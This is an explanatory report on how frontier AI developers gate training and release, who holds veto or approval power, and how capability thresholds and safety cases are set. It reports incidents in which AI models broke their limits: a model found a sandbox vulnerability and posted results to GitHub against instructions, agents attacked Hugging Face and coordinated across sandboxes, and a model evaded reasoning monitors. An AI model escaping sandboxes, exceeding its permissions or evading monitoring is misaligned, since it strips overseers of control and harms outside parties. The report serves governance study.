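# Internal review boards and veto rights in frontier AI development

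## How a frontier model gets from training to release

A frontier developer is a company that trains artificial intelligence models at or near the highest level of capability. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Before such a company trains a new model further, lets its staff use it or offers it to customers, some employees review the risks. They test the model, compare the results with the company's written policy (its safety framework) and send a recommendation or a decision up the hierarchy. A gate is a point that a model may pass only after such a review.

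Outsiders see little of a model before its release, and many of the measures in the frameworks are voluntary, according to the November 2025 update of the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), a research survey by an international group of experts. Much therefore depends on the company's own reviewers. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote that the danger of losing control of a model depends partly on whether its developers are "willing (or required) to hold it back when something looks wrong".

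People disagree about whether anyone inside a developer can hold a model back against management's wishes, and whether fixed, measurable criteria make engineers faster or slower. Both disputes depend on what a review can stop, which changes as a model moves from training to release.

### What a "no" stops at each stage

OpenAI's post *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. Research includes two quite different kinds of training, which makes four steps in total.

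The first stage is pre-training. Engineers run a huge amount of text through a network and adjust its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, until it is good at predicting what comes next. At the start there is no model to test, so reviewers can judge only the data, the training methods, the security of the computers that will hold the weights, and forecasts based on earlier models. Once the run is under way, testers can examine checkpoints, which are copies of the model that engineers save during training. In the first version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI (2023) promised tests before, during and after training, including whenever "effective compute" (computing power, adjusted for better methods) more than doubled.

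Refusing approval at this step prevents a model from being created or becoming more capable. Anthropic delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Amodei said in the same report that the company would wait longer if its safety and security work fell short by then. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that the company also assesses major new algorithms before building them into training, partly for how well people will be able to monitor the result.

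The next step is reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks, such as repairing a program, a grader scores each attempt, and the training procedure strengthens the behaviour that scored well. Much of a model's skill at using tools and working alone for hours comes from this step. The model also acts while it trains, so it can do damage long before release. Reviewers examine the tasks and the graders, since a poorly designed grader rewards cheating. They also examine the monitoring and the sandbox, the sealed-off computing environment in which the model acts. OpenAI considers it responsible to run frontier training without live internet access, and it has its own strongest models try to break out of the sandbox so that it can find weaknesses first.

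A veto during reinforcement learning stops training and leaves the model at a checkpoint. The model keeps what it has learned, and the company can resume from that checkpoint or an earlier one. A company can also stop only some of its training. In August 2026, after its agents had attacked the model-hosting site Hugging Face, OpenAI reported a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the models it meant to deploy. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer while smaller ones went ahead, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026).

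*Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) defines internal deployment as making a model available for use within the developer's own organisation. OpenAI's employees can connect a model to the wider internet, the chat service Slack, code repositories and internal infrastructure, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a summary of the November post by the Chinese technology site IT之家. Because the sandbox is largely gone at this stage, the company depends more on monitoring and on alignment, meaning the model's tendency to act as its developers intend. A decision against internal deployment keeps the model in the sandbox or withdraws it from staff who already have it.

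That second case has happened. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for very long tasks that a limited group of staff had begun to use under monitoring. In one internal evaluation, OpenAI had told the model to post its results only to Slack. The model spent an hour finding a vulnerability in its sandbox and then posted the results to GitHub, a public site for code, because the benchmark's instructions asked for that. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures it had seen into new tests, trained the model to retain instructions over long sessions, and added a monitor that follows a whole session instead of single actions. When it replayed a small set of the earlier episodes, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the misses to be of low severity. OpenAI then restored limited access for staff.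 The account is the company's own and the replay was small, but the tests before deployment had missed these failures, which is a concrete reason not to treat the review before a gate as the last one.

Outsiders know less about this stage than about release. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer from the safety organisation Apollo Research, described the governance of highly advanced systems inside companies as apparently absent. A year later, *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) reported that external oversight was still limited, while developers increasingly used their models to automate AI research. A company that blocks a model at this stage therefore forgoes its help in building the next one. Anthropic announced a narrow restriction of this kind in November 2026, a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier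 model to improve future ones. Amodei himself recommended 60 to 90 days in the same essay.

External deployment, or release, gives people outside the company access to the model, whether a few vetted partners or anyone with an account. Reviewers must now consider outsiders who want to misuse it. Vetoing the release costs the company sales and denies the public access, but the weights remain on the company's servers, where they could be stolen, and staff may keep using the model. A review body that could stop only the release would have no control over the risks of training and internal use.

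The decision also need not be all or nothing. In 2023 OpenAI had already listed limiting access to trusted parties as a possible safeguard. When Eadicicco (2026) reported Anthropic's pause on 30 November in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, the pause concerned *general* release. By then Anthropic had also delayed the full internal deployment of a frontier model. With the delay to pre-training, Anthropic had said no at three of the four steps.

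### Tests, thresholds and arguments

An evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do. Some resemble exams, such as one in which OpenAI's testers give the model the code and logs of a failed research experiment and ask it to identify the cause. When testing for dangerous abilities, testers want to see the worst case, so OpenAI committed in 2023 to testing versions it had tuned for misuse, first without safeguards and then with them. The difference between the two results roughly measures how well the safeguards work.

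A capability threshold is a described level of dangerous ability that triggers extra requirements. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two. A model with "High" capability could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and one with "Critical" capability could open unprecedented new ones. Under the April 2025 version of the *Preparedness Framework*, a High model needs sufficient safeguards before release, and a Critical model also needs them during development, whether or not the company plans to release it. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. Dragan, King and Dafoe (2024) explained in *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* that the company runs "early warning evaluations" often enough to get notice before a model reaches one of these levels. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls this kind of scheme "if-then commitments".

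A developer can still release a model that crosses a risk threshold. OpenAI determined that GPT-6.2 Astra met the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity and its High threshold for two other kinds of risk, and released the model in November 2026 with stricter safeguards.

Safeguards are measures that reduce the risk from a capable model. Some guard against misuse by users. An October 2024 plan on Anthropic's policy page (Anthropic, 2026) has four layers of this kind: access controls, classifiers that screen requests and answers in real time, slower but more thorough monitoring, and rapid response to newly found ways around the other layers. Other safeguards protect the weights from theft, for instance by requiring several people to authorise access. Sandboxes and monitoring of how staff use the model guard against unwanted actions by the model itself.

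When a developer releases a model, it reports its tests and safeguards in a system card. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, goes through the GPT-6.2 card part by part. The card covers internal deployment; biological, cyber and self-improvement risks; outside testers' results; and safeguards. It also includes unflattering findings, such as that Astra was better than its predecessor at evading some monitoring of its written reasoning. Because the card comes out with the model, outsiders can check a decision only after the company has made it.

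A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Aviation and nuclear power have long relied on them. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* has much the same form. One part sets out an argument in numbered claims, starting with the claim that the company's models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, and lists how the argument could fail. This lets a reviewer challenge a particular step, which is hard to do with a table of scores. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, proposes structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, though the company calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star". The guidelines do not cover internal or external deployment, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* pointed out.

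### From ethics councils to gates on training

Companies reviewed their AI work before the safety frameworks existed, but those reviews mostly dealt with other questions. Google published an ethical charter, its AI Principles, in June 2018, and in March 2019 it added a council of eight outside advisers. The council could examine projects and write reports but could not veto projects, MIT Technology Review (2019) reported. After a backlash inside and outside the company, Google closed the council on 4 April, little more than a week after creating it, and announced the closure in a note added to its *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (2019). The main concerns at the time were bias in facial recognition, lost jobs, and use by the police and the military, according to KQED's *Tech Giants' Initiatives to Address AI Ethics Concerns Under Scrutiny*.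 OpenAI came closer to the current question of whether a model is safe to release that same year, when it initially withheld its language model GPT-2 for fear of malicious uses. It later described that decision as one of several that showed caution disproportionate to the system's apparent power, in a passage quoted in thezvi's *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*.

Anthropic published the first version of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI followed in December and Google DeepMind in May 2024, the month in which OpenAI and other companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. By November 2025 at least 12 companies had published or announced a framework. Companies have continued to revise them. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 and had amended it three times by the end of May, and *OpenAI is rewriting its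 safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting its own by August. In May 2026 OpenAI also issued a separate governance framework to show how its practices fit a Californian statute and a European code of practice, although it remains unclear whether the EU's AI Act covers internal deployment. OpenAI's written policy has provided for review of training since 2023, when the company ruled out further development of any model still at "critical" risk after safeguards. By November 2026 review was also built into its technical systems. According to *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026), every OpenAI research job in which a model acts as an agent must be linked to an approved safety case, and a central system can cut off a job's access to the model within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

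### Advising, approving, delaying, vetoing

People who write about these reviews often say that a board "signs off" on a model, a phrase that can mean several things. In an invented case, a developer plans to release a model called Heron on 1 March. In mid-February, its testers find that the filter meant to block help with biological weapons fails on some reworded requests. The chief executive wants to keep the release date.

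If the review group can only advise, it writes a memo recommending a delay. The chief executive reads the memo, disagrees, and releases Heron on 1 March without breaking any rule.

If the group has the power to approve, Heron cannot be released until the group says yes, so the group can block the release simply by not responding. The value of this requirement depends on who the approver is. If it is the chief executive, the signature records who is accountable but adds no second judgement. If it is a group lower down, the rules may still allow an override, which is a decision by a higher authority to proceed against the reviewers.

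If the group has the power to delay, it can hold Heron for a set period, such as thirty days, or until somebody has retested the filter. This gives the group time to collect evidence, though it means the chief executive misses the launch date. When the delay ends, the decision returns to the chief executive. Even a short delay matters in this industry, because Amodei estimates that only a few months often separate the leading American companies.

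A veto is the power to stop a decision without the consent of those who want to take it. If the group vetoes the release, Heron stays unreleased until the group changes its mind, even if the chief executive disagrees. But a group that has only a veto must use it to stop a release, so if nobody shows the group the filter results, Heron is released on schedule.

In practice, companies combine these powers. Under OpenAI's 2023 framework, an internal group advised, the leadership decided, and the board could reverse the decision. The advisers could not "filibuster", because the leadership was free to decide without them.

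A pause is weak evidence that reviewers hold a veto. Amodei described the delay to Anthropic's pre-training as a proactive step that no incident had prompted. Management's choice to delay may be to the company's credit, but it doesn't show whether the reviewers could have stopped the run if Amodei had wanted to start on time.

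## Who sits in review and who has the last word

A developer's written rules show who was entitled to insist on a pause, but not why the developer paused a particular model. At OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, executives or internal councils ordinarily decide whether to release a model. Above that level, the companies differ. OpenAI has a committee of nonprofit directors with an explicit power to halt releases, Anthropic needs the consent of an outside trust in one kind of case, and Google DeepMind relies on councils led by its own executives.

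### OpenAI's advisers and the executive they advise

OpenAI's rules for these decisions are in an appendix to version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, from April 2025. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of OpenAI's corporate restructuring, pointed out in September 2026 that the company had not updated this version for 17 months, although it had committed to reviewing it at least once a year. By then, OpenAI had begun the rewrite that Constantin reported in August. OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, refers readers to the 2025 appendix for details of who decides on deployment. When announcing that document, OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

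Under the appendix, a Safety Advisory Group of OpenAI leaders from several departments reviews each model that the framework covers. The chief executive, Sam Altman, or a person he designates, appoints the members and the chair, who makes any final decision the group needs. Members serve for one year, and Altman may reappoint them. OpenAI says the short terms combine experience with fresh perspectives, which is reasonable, but they also give Altman a good deal of influence over the advice he gets, because he can decline to reappoint an adviser who objects too often without having to dismiss them.

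The group only makes a recommendation on the release, but it decides some other matters itself. It approves the threat models, which describe how a model could lead to severe harm, and rules on whether the framework covers a model when that is unclear. It can also ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or testing by outside experts, when automated tests leave room for doubt.

Heron, the invented model whose filter fails on some reworded requests, would pass through OpenAI's process like this:

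1. Staff compile the test results in a Capabilities Report, and the advisory group decides whether Heron has crossed a capability threshold.
2. If it has, staff write a Safeguards Report. They list the ways Heron could cause severe harm, the safeguards against each, the evidence that those safeguards work, and the risk that remains.
3. The group recommends release, asks for more testing, or finds the safeguards insufficient and proposes changes, for instance giving Heron only to vetted laboratories. It should keep its demands "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible".
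4. Altman accepts or rejects the recommendation. He can accept the remaining risk and release Heron on 1 March.

OpenAI also kept its rule against filibusters in the 2025 version, so Altman may decide without the group's participation. There is no restriction on whom he may designate to decide in his place, so it could be the executive whose product depends on the model's release.

The advisory group's advice can only be as good as the two reports it reads, and the framework does not specify who writes them. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a dispute about the staff who do this kind of work. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, and OpenAI replied that the team still existed. If the newspaper was right, the advisory group kept its formal powers but lost some of the people who supplied its evidence.

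In November 2026 OpenAI described the process more loosely, saying that staff "may" review their safety determinations with the advisory group and that the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees them. The word "may" leaves open whether the group sees every determination or only the difficult ones.

### The committee that can halt a release

OpenAI's board set up the Safety and Security Committee in May 2024 to make recommendations on safety decisions. Four directors led it: Bret Taylor (chair), Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Sam Altman (OpenAI, 2024). As chief executive, Altman was therefore helping to review decisions for which he was responsible. Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general, joined the committee in June.

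In September 2024, OpenAI announced in *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) that the committee would become independent. Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, would chair it, with D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman as members. Taylor and Altman were no longer listed. Company leaders would brief the committee on the safety tests for major releases, and the committee, "along with the full board", could delay a release until its concerns were addressed.

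OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025 gave outside authorities some influence over that power. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the business became OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation, which must advance a stated mission and consider interests besides those of its shareholders. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities and could have objected, both obtained commitments before letting the restructuring go ahead.

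Under paragraph 11 of the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), dated 27 October, the committee can order the company to reduce a risk, and can go as far as "halting the release" of a model. It keeps this power even when the model's risk is low enough for release under the thresholds that apply. So Heron could pass every test in the Preparedness Framework and the committee could still hold it back. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) announced the same power the next day.

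Paragraph 9 may go further. It commits the company and the Foundation to sign a contract that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. A right to approve is stronger than a right to halt, but "effective" is vague. It could mean that the company must always ask first, or only that the committee can always intervene. The contract presumably settles this. Not For Private Gain has called on OpenAI to disclose the contract's wording, along with the September 2024 board resolution that sets out the committee's authority. Until OpenAI does, outsiders cannot tell which actions count as relating to safety and security.

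It is also unclear whether the committee can halt a training run. The memorandum explicitly allows it to halt releases and gives it oversight of "model development", but does not state as plainly that it can stop training. That power would have to come from its general authority to require mitigation measures or from its approval right. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal evaluation, so a committee that could act only on releases could not have acted until after the attack.

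#### The people on it

The attorneys general tried to protect the committee from commercial pressure by keeping it in the Foundation, away from the company, and by requiring the company's directors to consider only the mission when they deal with safety and security. In an ordinary corporation, a director who blocked a profitable release might have to explain the decision to investors. Here, the directors may not weigh shareholders' financial interests on safety and security questions, so lost profit is not a valid objection. An executive who wants to release a model can still argue that the release serves OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity.

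Keeping the committee in the Foundation separates it from the company less than one might expect, because the two have almost the same directors. OpenAI's *Our structure* explains the overlap as a way to avoid "fragmented governance". Altman sits on both boards. Kolter was at first the only Foundation director without a vote at the company. He attends the company's board meetings as an observer and receives the same information as its directors, including anything they get on safety and security. The other members of the 2024 committee vote on the company's board, so they may help set a commercial strategy and later have to decide, as committee members, whether to interrupt it. To address this, the memorandum provides for annual training for directors who serve on both boards about their duties to each.

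Both attorneys general also required OpenAI to appoint, within a year of the restructuring, a second director who would serve only the Foundation. OpenAI first added David Vélez and Robin Vince to both boards. Not For Private Gain objected that each runs a company that is a large enough OpenAI customer to be profiled on OpenAI's website. In September 2026, the Foundation announced that Paul Christiano would join its board and the committee, with only an observer's seat at the company. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and founded the Alignment Research Center. He also advises the US government's AI testing body, where he will recuse himself from OpenAI matters and all model evaluations.

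Christiano's appointment fits the Delaware condition, which calls for two Foundation directors outside the company's board. California's text instead refers to "at least one current NFP director" (NFP means the nonprofit), and Christiano, who joined in September 2026, was not a director in October 2025. The announcement links his appointment to the commitments in general terms, with no mention of whether it fulfils this one. The practical difference is small, since he is as separate from the company as a longer-serving director would be.

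If the 2024 members have all stayed, the committee now has five members: Kolter, Christiano, D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman. Inside Philanthropy still listed Nakasone as a member in August 2026. With that membership, three of the five also vote on the company's board.

#### How secure the power is

The Foundation's board could in principle work around the committee, because it defined the committee's authority in a resolution and a board can usually amend its own resolutions. The Foundation must give California's attorney general advance notice of any material change, but it does not need the attorney general's consent. The attorney general still has some leverage, because disputes over the memorandum go to the Superior Court in San Francisco and neither side can end the agreement alone.

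The Foundation can also replace the company's directors, which gives it strong but incomplete control. Not For Private Gain noted in its analysis of the completed restructuring that the Foundation alone can appoint directors but shares the right to remove them. The group has also asked whether the committee's contractual rights would survive if OpenAI sold shares to the public.

A more immediate weakness is the committee's limited capacity. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation employs anyone to help them with oversight. Kolter has testified that the committee formally requested two delays, but a committee without its own staff must rely on what executives put in their briefings and what employees are willing to report.

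On paper, the Preparedness Framework gives employees some protection. They can ask for a summary of test results and of the advisory group's recommendation, and they can report suspected violations. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had dismissed a week earlier, argue in their letter *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that this openness is now at risk. They write that the dismissals made former colleagues afraid to speak. This is one side of a dispute, and they acknowledge that other versions are circulating. They addressed the letter to the committee, the advisory group and a "Mission Advisory Council", which appears in neither the Preparedness Framework nor the memorandum.

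The committee also has a modest role in changing the rules. In September 2024 OpenAI promised an integrated safety framework that the committee would approve. Under the Frontier Governance Framework, the legal department manages revisions and presents material updates to the committee "for oversight". The board of OpenAI Ireland, the subsidiary responsible for the company's models in the European Union, also receives these updates and oversees risk there. The advisory group recommends changes to the Preparedness Framework and the chief executive decides on them, as he does on releases.

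### Anthropic's two officers and its trust

Anthropic leaves the ordinary decision to its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the company's safety framework. Under the February 2026 version of the policy, they inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust afterwards. Having a second decision-maker makes it harder for one person to approve a model without proper scrutiny, if the officer is willing to disagree with the chief executive.

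The Trust is a small group of outsiders with no financial stake in Anthropic. When the company introduced it in 2023, it said the trustees would choose a growing share of the board, and eventually a majority. The trustees cannot ordinarily veto a release, so their main influence is indirect: they help choose the directors who supervise the chief executive. Anthropic also designed the Trust so that a sufficiently large supermajority of shareholders can change its powers without the trustees' agreement.

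The procedure changes when marginal risk plays a major role in the decision. The board and the Trust must then both approve, and either could refuse. Marginal risk is the risk a model adds beyond what other developers' models already pose. For example, if a rival has released a model that gives substantial help with cyberattacks, Anthropic could argue that its own model, with similar abilities, makes the world only slightly more dangerous.

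This argument can be correct, but it deserves suspicion because every developer can use it, and if each one points to the others, all of them can lower their safeguards together. OpenAI addresses this problem by limiting when it may lower its safeguards in response to a rival. It must rigorously confirm what the rival did, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly and stay more protective than the rival. OpenAI's own executives judge whether the company meets these conditions. Anthropic's rule instead brings in people who do not run the company, which seems the better protection against wishful reasoning, although it works only if the two officers admit that marginal risk was a major part of their case.

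Version 3.2 of Anthropic's policy, from April 2026, also gave the Trust powers over external review, in which outside experts examine the company's reasoning about risk. These powers may prove as important as the right to approve, because a company that controls its own outside review can favour sympathetic reviewers or narrow their questions. Trustees with no financial interest have less reason to do either.

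### Councils and executives at the other developers

Before Google DeepMind releases a model that has reached one of the Critical Capability Levels in its Frontier Safety Framework, staff write a safety case, and the "appropriate corporate governance body" must find it adequate. The framework is more specific about the safety case than about who reviews it. Version 2, from February 2025, gave three examples of bodies that could approve the company's response to a dangerous capability: the Responsibility and Safety Council, the AGI Safety Council, and Google's Trust and Compliance Council.

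Google DeepMind described two internal councils in April 2025. The Responsibility and Safety Council, co-chaired by Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer, and Helen King, a vice-president, reviewed research, projects and collaborations against Google's AI Principles. The AGI Safety Council, led by the co-founder Shane Legg, worked on extreme risks from future AI systems with very general abilities.

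A Google DeepMind council that must find a safety case adequate has the power to approve, which on paper gives it more power than OpenAI's advisory group. But the councils are internal bodies under senior executives, and the framework lets the company decide which of them is "appropriate" in a given case. The framework also does not provide a separate veto for directors or trustees. If Google DeepMind concludes that a model poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety, it aims to share information with government authorities.

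The other large American developers keep the decision with executives. Meta's February 2025 framework let a leadership team approve a release, ask for more testing or demand further safeguards. Microsoft's framework, published the same month, left the decision to the executive officers responsible for AI governance or their delegates. In August 2025 xAI said it intended to assign "risk owners" to reduce particular dangers, a job that does not necessarily include the power to hold back a model.

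The table sets out the ordinary path to a release at the three companies with the most developed arrangements.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Drafts** | Staff (Capabilities and Safeguards Reports) | Staff (Risk Report) | Staff (safety case) |
| **Advises** | Safety Advisory Group | Outside reviewers, in some cases | Internal experts |
| **Decides** | Chief executive or a person he designates | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The "appropriate corporate governance body" |
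| **Can stop the release against the decider's wishes** | Safety and Security Committee; full board | Board or Trust, if marginal risk plays a major role | No separate body named |
| **Learns afterwards** | Employees who ask; the public, through system cards | Board and Trust, in other cases | Government authorities, in some cases |

### What each design is meant to prevent

Banks and industrial companies had to supervise risk long before AI developers did, and some researchers have adapted their solutions. Jonas Schuett, Anka Reuel and Alexis Carlier, in *How to Design an AI Ethics Board* (2023), divide the design of a board into five choices: what it is responsible for, what legal structure it has, who sits on it, how it decides and whether its decisions bind the company, and what resources it needs. Binding decisions stop management from ignoring the board's advice, which Google would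 have been free to do with its short-lived council of 2019. A separate legal structure makes it harder for management to abolish a board that causes trouble. Resources keep the board from depending on the people it supervises.

By these standards, OpenAI's committee has a strong legal position and binding powers, but its membership overlaps heavily with the company's board and it has few visible resources. The advisory group is close to the work and can ask for evidence, but it has no binding power over releases.

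Schuett's *Three Lines of Defense Against Risks From AI* (2022) applies a framework common in finance. The people whose work creates a risk, such as the researchers who train a model, are the first line and are responsible for managing it. The second line is specialists who set standards, advise and monitor. Internal auditors, the third line, check whether the other two are doing what they claim. The purpose is to prevent gaps in which every team assumes another is handling a danger.

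OpenAI had a gap of this sort in 2026. According to Not For Private Gain, an OpenAI team noticed in May that agents from separate sandboxes were communicating on an improvised message board, but nobody understood the significance. Two months later the agents attacked Hugging Face. The people closest to the models had seen the warning, but no one decided to stop. OpenAI's advisory group belongs to the second line, since it oversees the framework and advises the chief executive. It cannot also serve as the third line, because it would then be auditing its own work.

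In *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function* (2023), Schuett argues for that third line. Internal auditors work inside the company but report directly to the board, usually to its audit committee. They would check whether the testers tested the version the company plans to release, whether anyone followed up the failed filter, and whether the report to the directors mentioned it. They would not decide whether Heron is safe. Their checks mean the board doesn't have to rely entirely on management's account. Employees could also take concerns to them. Schuett concedes that internal audit slows work down, that senior management can capture it, and that it helps only if the auditors are good enough to recognise poor practice.

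OpenAI's structure would make the auditors' reporting line awkward. Under the memorandum, the Audit and Risk Committee belongs to the company, while Kolter's Safety and Security Committee belongs to the Foundation. If auditors reported only to the Audit and Risk Committee, Kolter's committee could remain as dependent on briefings as before. But the Foundation could ask for its own help. Paragraph 13 requires the company to provide, free of charge, the staff and services the Foundation reasonably needs for its mission, and the Foundation's board decides any disagreement about what is reasonable.

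## How release criteria are set

To judge whether Heron's leaky filter should delay its release, the developer needs release criteria, the conditions that a model or its safeguards must meet before release. For a dangerous ability, staff set these criteria in four steps. They write a threat model describing a harm, identify the ability a model would need to cause it (the capability threshold), choose evaluations that should reveal that ability, and set a standard for the safeguards that a model with the ability must have. An error in an early step affects the later ones, so if staff identify the wrong ability, even a flawless evaluation will give the wrong answer.

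### Choosing which dangers to track

OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Under the April 2025 version of its framework, the company tracks a danger only if it passes five tests. Cyberattacks are among the dangers OpenAI tracks, and an attack on a power grid illustrates the tests:

- **Plausible.** There must be a causal path from the model to the harm. Here, a model finds a flaw in the grid's control software and an attacker uses it to cut off the electricity.
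- **Measurable.** OpenAI must be able to build or adopt tests of abilities that closely track the harm, such as breaking into practice networks.
- **Severe.** The path must lead to harm on the scale just described. Defacing the power company's website would not count.
- **Net new.** Attackers could not have done the same thing, at that scale or cost, with the tools available in 2021.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable.** People feel the harm at once, or nobody has a feasible way to repair it. Hospital patients may die before engineers restore the power.

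The date in the fourth test matters because, if OpenAI compared each model only with the one before, many small increases in risk could add up to a large new danger without any of them looking alarming. The other developers also use fixed baselines. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, measures "uplift", the extra help a model gives an attacker, against a world without generative AI. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) suggests comparing models with the best ones of 2023 for one of its biological weapons thresholds.

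The second test can exclude serious dangers that are hard to measure. OpenAI put several of these in "research categories", which have no High or Critical thresholds. One is long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction. OpenAI's agents did something very like that when they attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. A year earlier, OpenAI's entry on cybersecurity had warned that a model with both long-range autonomy and cyberattack capabilities could bypass sandboxing and monitoring, and so compromise the company's control over every other risk. That version still kept autonomy as a research category.

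Developers also disagree about which dangers release criteria should cover. OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in 2025 and now handles it through usage policies and misuse investigations. Google DeepMind has a threshold for harmful manipulation but describes it as exploratory. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework has risk tiers for harmful manipulation and loss of control, so the company has one list of dangers for its own preparedness process and another for regulators.

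### Where developers draw the line

A model reaches OpenAI's High level in cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations. It could do this by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets", or by automating the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in practice.

There are also two ways to reach the Critical level. One is to find zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's makers) and develop working exploits for them in many hardened critical systems without human help. The other is to invent and carry out new strategies for attacking hardened targets when given only a broad goal.

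The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* finds the High threshold vague and the Critical one extremely high. It also objects to the emphasis on automation, since a model could make human attackers far more effective long before it could replace them. This objection is fair, because ten hackers who work five times as fast do the work of fifty, even if the model automates no operation from start to finish. OpenAI could still classify such a model as High, since its definition gives automation as an example of removing a bottleneck and not as a condition, but the wording doesn't require OpenAI to do so.

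When OpenAI published its definition of the Critical threshold in April 2025, it had not yet written a safeguard standard for models that met it. Its framework instead required the company to halt further development until it had specified one. In August 2026, OpenAI thought its model Astra might have reached the threshold, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company had changed several safety practices because of that finding and the Hugging Face breach. After more tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed on 1 September that Astra met the threshold, less than 17 months after the definition was published. Setting the threshold before the safeguards was better than having no threshold, but it meant that OpenAI might have to design the safeguards after it had finished a model that needed them.

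Google DeepMind identifies the main foreseeable paths to severe harm, then defines a Critical Capability Level as the minimum set of abilities a model would need to follow one. Cybersecurity has a single level, which a model reaches when it gives enough uplift with high-impact attacks to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale".

OpenAI's cyber thresholds mostly describe what a model can do, whereas Google DeepMind's describes the harm that would follow. Testers can check more directly whether a model can find and exploit a flaw, but to estimate harm they also have to guess how many attackers would use the model, how skilled those attackers are, and how quickly defenders would respond. A threshold based on harm is closer to what people care about, but the guesses leave more room for disagreement about whether a model has crossed it.

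In April 2026, Google DeepMind added Tracked Capability Levels for harm that is "significant" but not severe, whereas OpenAI's High level concerns severe harm. Google DeepMind has defined two of these levels so far, neither for cybersecurity. One covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The other covers stealth and situational awareness, meaning a model's ability to get around basic oversight and to discover and use details of its own situation. A model reaches this second level when Google DeepMind "cannot rule out" that it could significantly undermine human control without further safeguards.

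*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a critique by a staff member of the research organisation GovAI, welcomes the earlier warning but calls the stealth threshold vague, because it is unclear which tests would show that a model had reached it. The critique also points out that the framework never explains how significant harm differs from severe harm. Both complaints seem right. Still, an advantage of "cannot rule out" is that the developer must treat the model as having reached the level if the evidence is inconclusive. The new version also improves on version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), whose misalignment levels were illustrative and had no criteria for accepting the risk.

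### From a test score to a threshold

No single test score is equivalent to "automating operations against reasonably hardened targets". If Heron breaks into 40 of 50 practice networks, someone still has to decide what that implies for a real company's network, which has defenders and unfamiliar software. OpenAI therefore says its evaluations indicate that a model *may* have reached a threshold.

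Testers also have to bring out a model's full ability, a process called elicitation. They give the model suitable tools and plenty of computing power, and try different instructions. If they make little effort, a poor score may reflect the testing more than the model's ability. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, compared developers' policies in an edition of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and found provisions on accountability in 12 but on elicitation in only seven.

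Google DeepMind sets an "alert threshold" below each Critical Capability Level to catch a model that might reach the level before the next full assessment. For instance, if scores on a test could rise by 15 points between assessments, and experts associate a score of 80 with the dangerous ability, the threshold should be 65 or lower. When a model reaches the threshold, experts investigate and the company draws up a response plan. If they conclude that the model is still far from the level and its risks remain acceptable, the plan may include moving the threshold. This is sensible when the threshold was set too low, but the company that decides whether to move it is also the one whose release an alert could delay.

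A new version of a model doesn't always get a full assessment. Google DeepMind first checks whether the version has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better, and then whether the difference could undermine its earlier reasons for accepting the risk. This saves much repeated work, but it could miss a dangerous ability that improves while general benchmark scores barely change.

### How good the safeguards must be

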